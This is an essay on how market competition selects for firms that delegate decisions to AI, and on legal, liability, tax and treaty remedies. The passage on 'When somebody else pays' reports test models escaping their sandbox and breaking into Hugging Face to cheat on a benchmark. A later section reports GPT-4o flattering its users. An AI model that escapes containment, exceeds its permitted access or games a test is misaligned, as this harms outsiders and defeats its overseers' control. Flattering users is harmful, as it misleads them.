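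The result depends on which average one uses. A firm that grows by 50 percent one year and shrinks by 50 percent the next has an arithmetic mean growth rate of zero, but ends at 75 percent of its original size, because 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The geometric mean of the two multipliers, which is the square root of their product, is 0.87, a loss of 13 percent a year. The geometric mean describes a single firm's long-run growth because its good and bad years multiply together. For a large group of firms, whose sizes in the same year add together, the arithmetic mean describes the group's growth.

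For a typical delegating firm, the calculation is:

1. In an ordinary year, the firm multiplies its size by 1.10. In a disaster year, it multiplies it by 1.10 × 0.2 = 0.22.
2. Over many years, a fraction *q* of the years bring a disaster, so the geometric mean is 1.10 × 0.2^*q*.
3. A cautious firm multiplies its size by 1.04. The two are equal when 0.2^*q* = 1.04/1.10, which gives *q* = 0.035.

A typical delegating firm falls behind in the long run if disasters come more often than about once in 29 years, or 3.5 percent of years.

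Delegating firms as a group can withstand more frequent disasters than a single firm can. If disasters strike many firms independently, about a fraction *q* of them have one each year, and the group grows by a factor of 1.10 × (1 − 0.8*q*). This equals 1.04 when *q* is 0.068, so the group keeps gaining share as long as each firm has a disaster less often than about once in 15 years.

Suppose *q* is 5 percent, between the two limits. A typical delegating firm then grows by only 1.5 percent a year, while delegating firms as a group grow by 5.6 percent. If the group starts with half the industry, it has about 65 percent after forty years, even though three in five delegating firms are by then smaller than a cautious firm that started at the same size. About an eighth of delegating firms have avoided disaster, and these have grown 45-fold and account for two-thirds of the group's activity. An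 adviser could correctly tell every executive in this industry that her firm would probably do worse by delegating, but delegation would still spread. An economist using the Price equation, which also averages across firms, would find selection in favour of delegation.

The higher limit applies only while the group contains many firms. If a few lucky firms came to hold nearly all of the group's activity, their disasters would no longer average out, and the limit would fall gradually towards 3.5 percent. With hundreds of firms, this would take well over a century.

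### When every delegator uses the same model

Delegating firms that buy the same AI system may all fail at once. If they do, the group behaves like a single firm, and its limit is also 3.5 percent. If the chance of disaster is 5 percent a year, the most likely number of failures in forty years is two, and with two the group's share falls from half the industry to about 27 percent.

Competition therefore punishes delegation more harshly in the long run when firms depend on one model, but the danger is also harder to see beforehand. An industry of several hundred firms that fail separately sees a few disasters every year. If the firms fail together, there is a 60 percent chance of no failure in ten years, in which case delegating firms grow from half the industry to 64 percent of it. Boards look back about four years when they judge a chief executive, and the chance of no failure in that time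 is 81 percent.

### Firms that keep money in reserve

The example fixes how much each firm risks. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) let entrepreneurs choose how much to risk, and reached the opposite conclusion to Friedman's.

1. An entrepreneur raises money from investors. The firm's earnings then vary at random around an average.
2. The entrepreneur decides how much to pay out and how much to keep in reserve. If the reserve falls to zero, the firm fails.
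3. A profit maximizer wants the highest expected total of payouts, counting later ones for less. Because each further dollar of capital earns less than the one before, the best policy is to build the reserve up to a certain level and pay out everything above it.
4. The reserve therefore never exceeds that level, and sooner or later a long enough run of losses uses it up.

A firm that always pays out less than its average earnings can keep adding to its reserve and has some chance of never failing. If investors finance enough firms like this, nearly all the firms still operating after a long time will be firms that did not maximize profits, even if new profit maximizers enter every year.

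This is encouraging for a leader who is right about a danger to her own firm. She can keep human reviewers for the same reason that other firms keep cash. She would accept lower profits and expect a better chance of surviving than her rivals. Her investors would have to accept the lower profits too, and in the model they do so as long as the best firms can earn more than investors demand, which leaves those firms some room to be cautious. Dutta and Radner found one exception, which is that if anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, no profit-seeking investor would finance a firm that did anything else. Fully automated companies that could copy their own managers would come closer to this condition than any company has so far, although the exception does not apply if copying takes even a short time.

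The model also leaves out takeovers. Dutta and Radner note that a manager who accumulates too much capital could lose control of a healthy firm to a buyer, unless takeovers are expensive. Their result concerns the very long run, so it is little help to a leader whose rivals are likely to prosper for the next twenty years.

### Being right is not always an advantage

Leaders who underestimate a danger can outgrow those who judge it accurately. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models investors who misjudge how much returns vary. These investors can earn more on average than rational investors with a similar dislike of risk. They take too much risk and spend more, but in the model they almost certainly end up with a large share of all wealth.

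The geometric mean helps explain how this can happen. Imagine an investment that gains 30 percent or loses 20 percent each year, with equal probability. An investor who understands the risk but dislikes it puts in a quarter of her wealth, and her total wealth grows by about 1.1 percent a year in the long run. An investor who underestimates the risk puts in three-quarters, and her wealth grows by about 2 percent a year. The mistake only helps up to a point, since an investor who borrowed enough to put in twice her wealth would lose about 2 percent a year.

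The same can happen with delegation. If the yearly chance of disaster in the earlier example is 2 percent, a typical delegating firm grows by 6.5 percent a year. A leader who knows the exact disaster risk, and refuses to delegate because she could lose most of her company, sees it grow by 4 percent a year. Her company falls behind that of a rival who delegates because he wrongly believes that the AI never fails.

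De Long and colleagues assumed that the mistaken investors do not affect prices. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) studied whole economies in which prices adjust. When markets are complete, meaning that people can trade a contract on every possible event, only patience and beliefs determine who survives. Among equally patient people, the market favours those who learn from evidence and have not ruled out the truth from the start. When markets are incomplete, this result may not hold. Blume and Easley's 1992 paper had shown that if all traders save at the same rate, the market favours portfolios whose value grows fastest, and these need not belong to the traders with the most accurate beliefs. In a later paper, they found that even traders who meet this earlier work's conditions for survival may not survive.

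In a complete market, a leader who expected insurers that delegate to AI to fail could buy a contract that paid out if they did. Overconfident rivals would sell it to her cheaply, and she could use the payout to expand while they shrank. Real markets offer only rough substitutes, such as betting against the rivals' shares. That bet can lose money for years before it pays off, and many of Tony Dye's clients did not wait that long.

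### AI executives in a downturn

An experiment with simulated companies offers some evidence on whether an AI system that takes too much risk loses its position. Hamza Mudassir and colleagues described it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2024. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024), it involved 344 participants and a game modelled on the car industry. Each player ran a company and tried to raise its market value for as long as possible before a simulated board dismissed them.

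In an article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2024), the researchers compared how GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the two best students and two senior bank executives did in a business game. GPT-4o did better on nearly every measure, including profit and market share, but the game's board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the students. GPT-4o had kept pushing for growth after a run of early successes, and then the game simulated the market collapse of the Covid-19 pandemic. The students had avoided rigid contracts and kept their inventories low. The executives made much the same mistake as GPT-4o. They lasted longer than GPT-4o but not as long as the students, according to TechSpot.

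The board punished internal harm, as sceptics would hope. But it also dismissed two people for the same fault, and before the shock, anyone comparing results would have preferred the AI. Four people are too few to generalise from. Mudassir also founded the company that designed the game.

Newer models have also run out of money when conditions changed. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) put eleven of them in charge of a simulated lender's finances for 132 months. Only 16 percent of the runs lasted to the end, whereas both finance professionals who tried the task succeeded. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned. By then the professionals had built up more than $150 million in cash, the kind of reserve that keeps firms alive in Dutta and Radner's model, while most of the models still had roughly the $15 million they started with. In *CEO-Bench*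 (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), models ran a simulated start-up for 500 days. Only three finished with more money than they began with, and none did as well as a program following fixed rules.

The strongest models are already less likely to ruin the companies they run. In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) placed eight AI-run companies in a single market for 500 days. The weakest model went bankrupt in 37.5 percent of its runs, but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 Max never did. Competition probably helps here, because customers have good reason to abandon a model that bankrupts its users. If that continues, a growing share of the remaining disasters will be ones in which someone other than the user bears the loss.

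None of these simulations compared an AI executive with the same AI under a human veto, so they can't show how many of the failures a person would have prevented.

### When somebody else pays

A firm that shifts part of the damage onto outsiders can survive more disasters. If outsiders bear half of each loss in the earlier example, the delegating firm loses 40 percent of its size instead of 80. A typical delegating firm then falls behind at a disaster rate of 11 percent instead of 3.5 percent, although each disaster does as much total damage as before.

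*CEO Arena* measured how AI executives affected one group of outsiders, rival companies. Yan and colleagues replaced each AI executive in turn with a program that followed fixed rules, then ran the market again. GPT-5.6 Sol earned about $132,000 more than the program did in the same company, but the other seven companies together earned $221,000 less, so total market earnings were about $90,000 lower. GPT-6 Astra earned $116,000 more than the program, and its rivals together earned $350,000 more. These are averages of three runs, and Sol's effect on the whole market was positive in one of them. The scores leave out customers, who may have benefited from tougher competition. But if profits determined which companies grew, both models would spread, regardless of their effect on rivals.

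Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that when firms have market power, a firm that gives up some of its own profit can outlast profit-maximizing competitors if doing so reduces their profits more than its own.

An OpenAI test caused external harm in July 2026. The company was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI systems find and exploit software flaws. According to Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*, the models used an unknown flaw to escape their restricted environment, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find information that would help them cheat on the test. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July.

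The immediate harm fell on Hugging Face, which detected the attack itself and had to work out what the intruders had done. Jacobs (2026) reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that commercial AI tools refused to process the attackers' code because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. Hugging Face instead used an open model on its own computers to go through more than 17,000 actions. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only several days after the break-in, when Hugging Face had already contained it. A company can't respond to harm it doesn't know it has caused, even if its leaders take warnings seriously.

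Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' full records and provide $100 million worth of computing power for work on cyber defences, instead of suing. OpenAI had agreed to neither request as of 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). Two days later, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other* (Moon, 2026) reported that other services had also been breached.

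The break-in also disrupted OpenAI, which had to investigate and later chose to pause some of its training, though no rival forced it to. Some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment, which would make the break-in more a human error than a failure of the AI. It would have harmed outsiders in either case.

### A loss that every firm suffers

Harm that shrinks every firm by the same proportion does not change any firm's share of the industry. Suppose a delegating firm and a cautious firm both start the year at a size of 100 and grow to 110 and 104. Then a disaster destroys 80 percent of every firm, whoever caused it, which leaves them at 22 and 20.8. The delegating firm has 51.4 percent of their combined size both before and after the disaster. If such disasters came every other year, the industry would collapse, but delegation would spread through it just as fast as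 if they never came.

A general loss of human control, of the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe, would largely harm organisations whether or not they had delegated to AI. A hospital that kept its doctors in charge would operate under the same laws and in the same economy as one that did not. It could even suffer more if its patients had been paying extra for a doctor's judgment and could no longer afford it. Competition would then favour delegation more strongly as the harm grew.

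Losing control of a company would leave its owners worse off, but it may not count as internal harm for selection, which depends on whether the company grows and survives. In Dutta and Radner's model, the firms with a chance of lasting forever pay out less than they earn. A company whose AI managers kept reinvesting its profits, and whose owners could no longer stop them, might be one of these firms. Investors who foresaw this would not finance the company, but they might find out only after they had invested.

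A disaster that strikes all firms is not a shared harm in this sense if some firms survive it better than others. A recession affects a whole industry, but firms with large reserves survive it more often, so competition can favour them afterwards. Similarly, if firms throughout one country delegated too much and its economy failed, countries that had kept people in charge would gain ground. Selection between countries would work against a loss of human control only if some countries avoided the loss and remained strong enough to outgrow or resist the others. If people gradually lost control through trade, finance and software that all countries shared, there might be no such country.

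Financial markets would not help a leader who foresaw this either. She would need a contract that paid out if people lost control of companies and governments. But the seller would have to survive the event, and then either pay willingly or be forced to by a court. If people no longer controlled the courts, she could fail to collect even though she had been right.

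## Changing what competition rewards

A leader who can't profit from foreseeing a shared loss can still support a rule that binds her rivals as well as her own firm. The fifth premise, that the selection environment stays the same, fails if a government changes the law so that delegating no longer helps a firm grow. This is like moving the gasoline to another road in Alchian's example. The premise fails even if every executive ignores the warning.

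Airlines already operate under a rule of this kind. US regulations require at least two pilots on every large airliner, although an autopilot does most of the flying. Even executives who think the second pilot is a waste of money must pay for one, so no American airline can outgrow the others by flying with a single pilot.

An inspector can check that rule by counting the people in a cockpit. It is harder to check whether anyone reviewed an AI system's decisions, and a regulator that catches fewer offenders needs larger penalties. Suppose again that delegating firms grow by 10 percent a year and cautious firms by 4 percent, and that each year a regulator catches a tenth of the firms that delegate illegally. To cancel the advantage for delegating firms as a group, the penalty would have to shrink each firm caught by about 55 percent. If the regulator caught half of them, 11 percent would be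 enough.

A rule can also work without cancelling the whole advantage, because some leaders heed the warning. With a heeding rate of 0.05 and a growth advantage of 0.20, delegation would settle at 75 percent of activity. A rule that cut the advantage to 0.04 would make delegation die out, apart from a few new cases.

### Human review by law

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision, using the system's data or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the system's output, or finds it inaccurate, the employer may not use that output.

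The law makes violations easier to discover and challenge. An employer that relied primarily on a system must tell the employee so in writing, which informs the person with the most reason to complain. In a legal case, once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on it.

The civil penalty is only $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager two hours and costs $120, an employer that cared only about the penalty would save money by skipping the review unless the chance of having to pay was at least 24 percent. Lawsuits could cost the employer much more, because the law also mentions punitive damages and lawyers' fees. The law doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts that the courts will test this gap. A manager could also approve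 a dismissal after only glancing at the file, just as reviewers of computer code sometimes approve changes they have barely read.

The law does not restrict most delegation. A broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The version he signed exempts some work under federal defence contracts, and unions can waive it in a collective agreement that protects workers in other ways. The law also does not slow companies that no longer have employees, such as those in Critch's production web.

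The European Union's AI Act covers more decisions, including high-risk uses of AI in hiring, credit assessment, education and law enforcement, but it excludes military systems. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and organizations that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them. A bank could satisfy these duties by giving a trained employee a veto over a model's lending decisions. That still counts as delegation in the sense used here, so the Act sets a minimum level of review but does not forbid delegation.

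The duties have not yet taken effect because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The start date for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved to 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU cites delays in preparing technical standards as part of the background. A 16-month delay matters little by itself, because with a growth advantage of 0.20, delegating firms that held 10 percent of an industry would reach just under 13 percent in that time. Repeated postponements would matter more, particularly if firms that profited from one spent the money lobbying for the next.

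### Companies without a human in charge

A government could try to keep people in control through company law. Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, already requires every director of a corporation to be human. But a director who approves whatever an AI system recommends meets the requirement, and other kinds of company don't need directors.

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, argues that such requirements would fail even if legislators extended them. He builds on work by Shawn Bayern, a law professor who showed that anyone can put an algorithm in control of a limited liability company. The company can own property, sign contracts and go to court, so in effect the algorithm can too. LoPucki's argument has four parts.

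1. Algorithms can lawfully control American limited liability companies and most other types of company in most countries.
2. A company can quickly move its registration to a place with different rules.
3. Governments, especially in the United States, can't tell who controls the companies they register.
4. States compete for registrations. One that banned control by algorithms would lose business to others that allowed it.

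LoPucki concludes that it is virtually impossible for any government to regulate algorithmic control. He thinks companies that can choose their regulator will choose not to have one, whereas many legal scholars think competition between states improves company law by making it responsive to investors. If LoPucki is right, selection works on legal systems as well as firms, because the most permissive states attract the most registrations.

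Events since 2018 support his third point. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring most small companies to report who owned or controlled them, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. His fourth point is less certain. Delaware has kept its requirement for human directors through decades of competition. This may show that states can resist competitive pressure, or only that the pressure is weak, since anyone who wants a company without directors can form a limited liability company instead.

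Governments can also regulate a business where it operates, even if it is registered elsewhere. California's law protects employees of companies registered in Nevada, and an insurer needs a licence from each American state in which it sells policies. A company could not escape these rules by moving its registration, but it might by concealing who makes its decisions, if regulators saw only a human manager's signature. LoPucki expects companies run by algorithms to do best in crime, where they would be hard to catch and impossible to punish. A company that needs licences, bank accounts and a good reputation has much less to gain from hiding who makes its decisions.

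### Liability, insurance and taxes

Courts can reduce the growth advantage by making firms pay for the harm they cause others. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If it had won, firms could have avoided liability for mistakes by delegating work to machines.

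In the earlier example of rare disasters, a typical delegating firm that shifted half of each loss onto outsiders could withstand disasters in up to 11 percent of years. If courts made it compensate the outsiders in full, the limit would return to 3.5 percent.

Who is liable also matters. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules will treat software, including AI, as a product whose maker is liable for harm caused by its defects. Developers may then raise their prices, but they would charge a bank that uses a model for advice as much as one that lets it decide. Such rules could slow the spread of AI without giving any firm a reason to keep its human reviewers. Liability would reduce the advantage of delegation itself only if courts treated the lack of human review as a reason to hold a firm liable.

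A start-up with $5 million can't pay for $500 million of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it deters a large bank. Governments deal with this problem among drivers by requiring insurance. An insurer that covered AI decisions could charge less to firms with good human review, much as some insurers charge less for buildings with sprinklers. But insurers can't spread losses that hit all their customers at once, as might happen if thousands of firms used the same model. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A firm without cover bears its own losses, which may make it more cautious, but its victims may go unpaid.

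Courts and insurers cannot put a price on a general loss of human control, because no single firm causes it and a victim could not say which firm to sue.

A government can collect a tax without waiting for a victim to sue, but it must be able to find someone to pay it. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines a program that prepares tax returns for low-income people. If nobody could trace its owner, its income might go untaxed, and it could charge less than a traceable competitor. A tax on AI would then help untraceable AI spread. Fagan suggests paying a bounty to anyone who takes control of such a program and so becomes responsible for its taxes. He says this is not yet a significant problem, because owners normally identify themselves to collect their profits.

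### The AI layoff trap

Firms may automate more than is good for them even with perfect foresight. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that know they will eventually lose customers because of their layoffs. The following example uses proportions from one of the paper's illustrations, with a wage of $100.

1. Seven identical firms sell the same product. Each has the same number of tasks, and people do them for $100 each.
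2. AI can do a task for $30, which saves $70. But each further task is harder to automate. For every percentage point of its tasks that a firm has already automated, the next one costs $1 more to integrate.
3. A worker who loses a task loses $100 of income and recovers $30 through other work or benefits. She spent half her income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales.
4. The firms share those lost sales equally. The firm that replaced her therefore loses $5, and its six rivals lose the other $30.

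A firm deciding for itself automates until integrating the next task would cost $65, which is the $70 saving minus its own $5 of lost sales. It therefore automates 65 percent of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count all $35 of lost sales and stop at 35 percent. In general, with a saving of *c* per task, lost sales of *ℓ*, *N* firms and an integration cost that rises at a rate *k*, the shares are:

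*One firm deciding alone: (c − ℓ/N)/k*

*All firms deciding together: (c − ℓ)/k*

The gap between them is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*. The gap is zero for a monopolist, because it bears the whole loss. It grows with the number of competitors, so the model predicts that automation will be most excessive in industries with many small firms.

The table gives one firm's profit per task, averaged over all its tasks and compared with its profit if nobody automated.

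| The firm's own choice | The other six automate 35% | The other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Automates 35% | $6.1 more | $2.9 less |
| Automates 65% | $10.6 more | $1.6 more |

In the model, each of the seven firms earns more by automating 65 percent, whatever the other six do. They all do so and earn $1.6 per task, though they would earn $6.1 if they all held back. An accurate forecast wouldn't help, because the firms in the model already have one. A chief executive who held back alone would still lose nearly as many sales and would give up much of the saving from automation.

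A voluntary agreement would fail for the same reason. If all seven firms promised to stop at 35 percent, each could raise its profit from $6.1 to $10.6 by breaking its promise. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that rivals can't easily see how much a firm has automated, and that punishing a firm afterwards would not undo its investment. An agreement among only five of the seven would achieve less even if they kept it, because they would still ignore the losses of the other two and choose to automate 45 percent of their tasks.

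The remedy that works in the model is a tax on each automated task equal to the loss the firm imposes on its rivals, which is $30 in this example. The tax cuts the firm's gain from automating a task from $70 to $40, and after counting its own $5 of lost sales, the firm stops automating at 35 percent. If the government returns the revenue to the firms as equal lump sums, each earns the full $6.1. A tax on profits would not work, because it takes the same proportion of whatever the firm earns and leaves its best choice unchanged. A universal basic income would help the people who lost their jobs but would not change how many tasks firms automate. Retraining and giving workers a share of profits would narrow the gap without closing it.

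The tax would have to rise as AI improved. If AI produces more per task than a person does, each firm also hopes to take customers from its rivals by automating more. Those gains cancel out when all firms do this, but each still automates more in the hope of getting them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also warn that a tax in one country could move automation abroad, and they suggest an international agreement or a charge at the border to address this.

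The model describes a race to automate jobs. It leaves out selection among firms, because its firms are identical and choose once, so none grows at another's expense. It also counts a task as automated whether or not a person reviews the AI's work, and is little help in predicting which firms would keep control of their decisions. Layoffs so far have not been large enough to test the model.

The same reasoning applies to delegation, because each firm bears only a small part of the shared danger it creates. A tax on decisions that nobody reviews would in principle correct this, but it would be hard to set. A government can estimate lost wages from payroll records, but nobody knows how much human control a society loses when one more insurer stops having people review its claims.

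### Two more years in Geneva

No international authority can collect such a tax, so governments need treaties. They have mainly discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva in November 2026 for their five-yearly review conference. Campaigners quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) wanted them to start negotiating a binding treaty and finish within a year.

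Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed such negotiations, and around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) relays a *Guardian* report that Russia also drew out the talks. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Early on 21 November the members agreed to a compromise. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and then recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reports.

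Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a binding protocol, according to LB.ua, although its army has a strong reason to use autonomous drones. These positions are consistent, since both sides in a race may prefer that neither had the weapon.

Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate through the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to the Red Cross statement quoted by Anews. A treaty made this way could be stricter, but the countries with the most advanced weapons could refuse to join. Governments have already tried this with landmines.

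### Landmines and poison gas

In 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the convention, and they adopted one in 1997. More than 160 countries eventually joined, though the United States, Russia, China and India never did. Mines are a close comparison with AI because they are primitive autonomous weapons. A mine explodes when someone steps on it, without a soldier deciding at that moment whether the person should die.

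The ban held for about 25 years among most of its members. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, and Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations. All six border Russia, which had laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine. The five departing governments acted because they feared an invasion by a country that the ban did not bind. They still knew what mines do to civilians, and none had lost a war for lack of them, so their withdrawal is a race in the sense used here.

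The ban on chemical weapons has lasted longer, although governments have broken it repeatedly. A 1925 protocol prohibited their use in war, but Iraq used them against Iran in the 1980s. A 1993 convention also banned production and possession, and Syria used sarin again after joining it. Yet no member has withdrawn from the convention, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

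Several differences could explain this. The chemical weapons convention has 193 members, including Russia, China and the United States, so a member that obeys it faces fewer rivals who are free to ignore it. It has an international inspectorate, whereas the landmine ban relies mainly on governments to report on themselves. It also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, which gave companies a commercial reason to support joining. American chemical companies did so in 1997, partly because they feared losing exports.

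How useful the weapons are probably matters at least as much. Gas drifts with the wind, and well-equipped troops can protect themselves with masks and suits, so a country that gives it up loses little against a modern army. Iraq and Syria used it mainly against people with little protection. Mines let a small army slow a much larger one along hundreds of miles of border at low cost, so Finland could lose a good deal by giving them up. Inspectors alone would not have kept the five countries in the landmine ban, since they left because of Russia, which had never joined.

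Autonomous weapons resemble mines in most of these respects. They are useful, some are cheap, and leading military powers oppose a binding ban. They are also harder to inspect than mines or gas, because a software update could turn a drone that waits for an operator into one that doesn't. Japan's limits on firearms lasted partly because one government could enforce them throughout the country, but no government can enforce limits on drones worldwide.

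A narrower agreement might have better prospects. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, but only restrict the rest. Commanders have their own reasons to avoid unpredictable weapons, so they would give up less by accepting that ban than by accepting the one on weapons that target people. Ukraine's shortage of drone operators suggests that armies would find autonomous weapons that target people useful.

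### Honest advice for voters and governments

An honest warning could also persuade people to support a rule, even if it persuades no executive to hold back alone. In the layoff model, all seven owners would be better off under the tax. None would automate less without it, but each would have a reason to vote for it if they all understood the model. Workers and customers also vote on such rules, and they gain nothing from one firm's lead over another.

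Something like this happened with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Some manufacturers disputed the warning for years. After British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed in 1987 to cut production and to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. The warning succeeded by changing the rules for everyone, so companies could invest in substitutes without fearing that cheaper CFCs would undercut them. But CFC manufacturers could develop substitutes that did the same job, whereas a government that limits delegation to AI may be asking firms to accept slower growth indefinitely.

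Truthful AI advisers might make such agreements easier. A voter could ask how a proposed rule would affect her job and her insurance premium, and a small country's diplomats could analyse a draft treaty as thoroughly as a great power's diplomats can. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, of the research organization Forethought, argued in 2025 for faster development of AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and verification.

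Advisers may be able to help most with verification. In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating also reveals secrets that an enemy could use. An AI inspector might avoid this problem. Two rival states could each test the inspector, then let it examine their drones' software. It would report only whether the drones could attack without an operator, and erase everything else. Each state would still have to trust that the inspector had examined the software the other actually used, and that the other had not tampered with the inspector.

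Pessimists reply that governments face selection too. A country that limits delegation may lose companies and tax revenue to one that doesn't, and a minister who slows the economy may lose the next election. Firms may also lobby against limits, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. Business groups warned in 2025 that too much AI regulation would make California less competitive, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. Newsom vetoed that year's bill, but his stated reason was that it would burden businesses with notices about even harmless tools, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). He signed the narrower bill a year later, so lobbying may have weakened the rule but did not prevent it.

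Competition also affects the advisers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. If people prefer an adviser that tells them their own case is safe, honest advisers could lose customers to agreeable ones. Users of GPT-4o noticed the flattery and complained, but they would find it much harder to notice an adviser that slightly understated a danger twenty years away.

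A government faces less competitive pressure when it can withhold something valuable from those who ignore its rules. An insurer that sells policies to Californians has to obey California law, wherever it is registered and however much the law slows its growth. The state might lose some investment, but its 39 million residents would still need insurance. Estonia has no comparable leverage over the Russian army. Estonian voters could fully understand the dangers of autonomous weapons and still want them on the border until Russia accepted the same limits and allowed verification.
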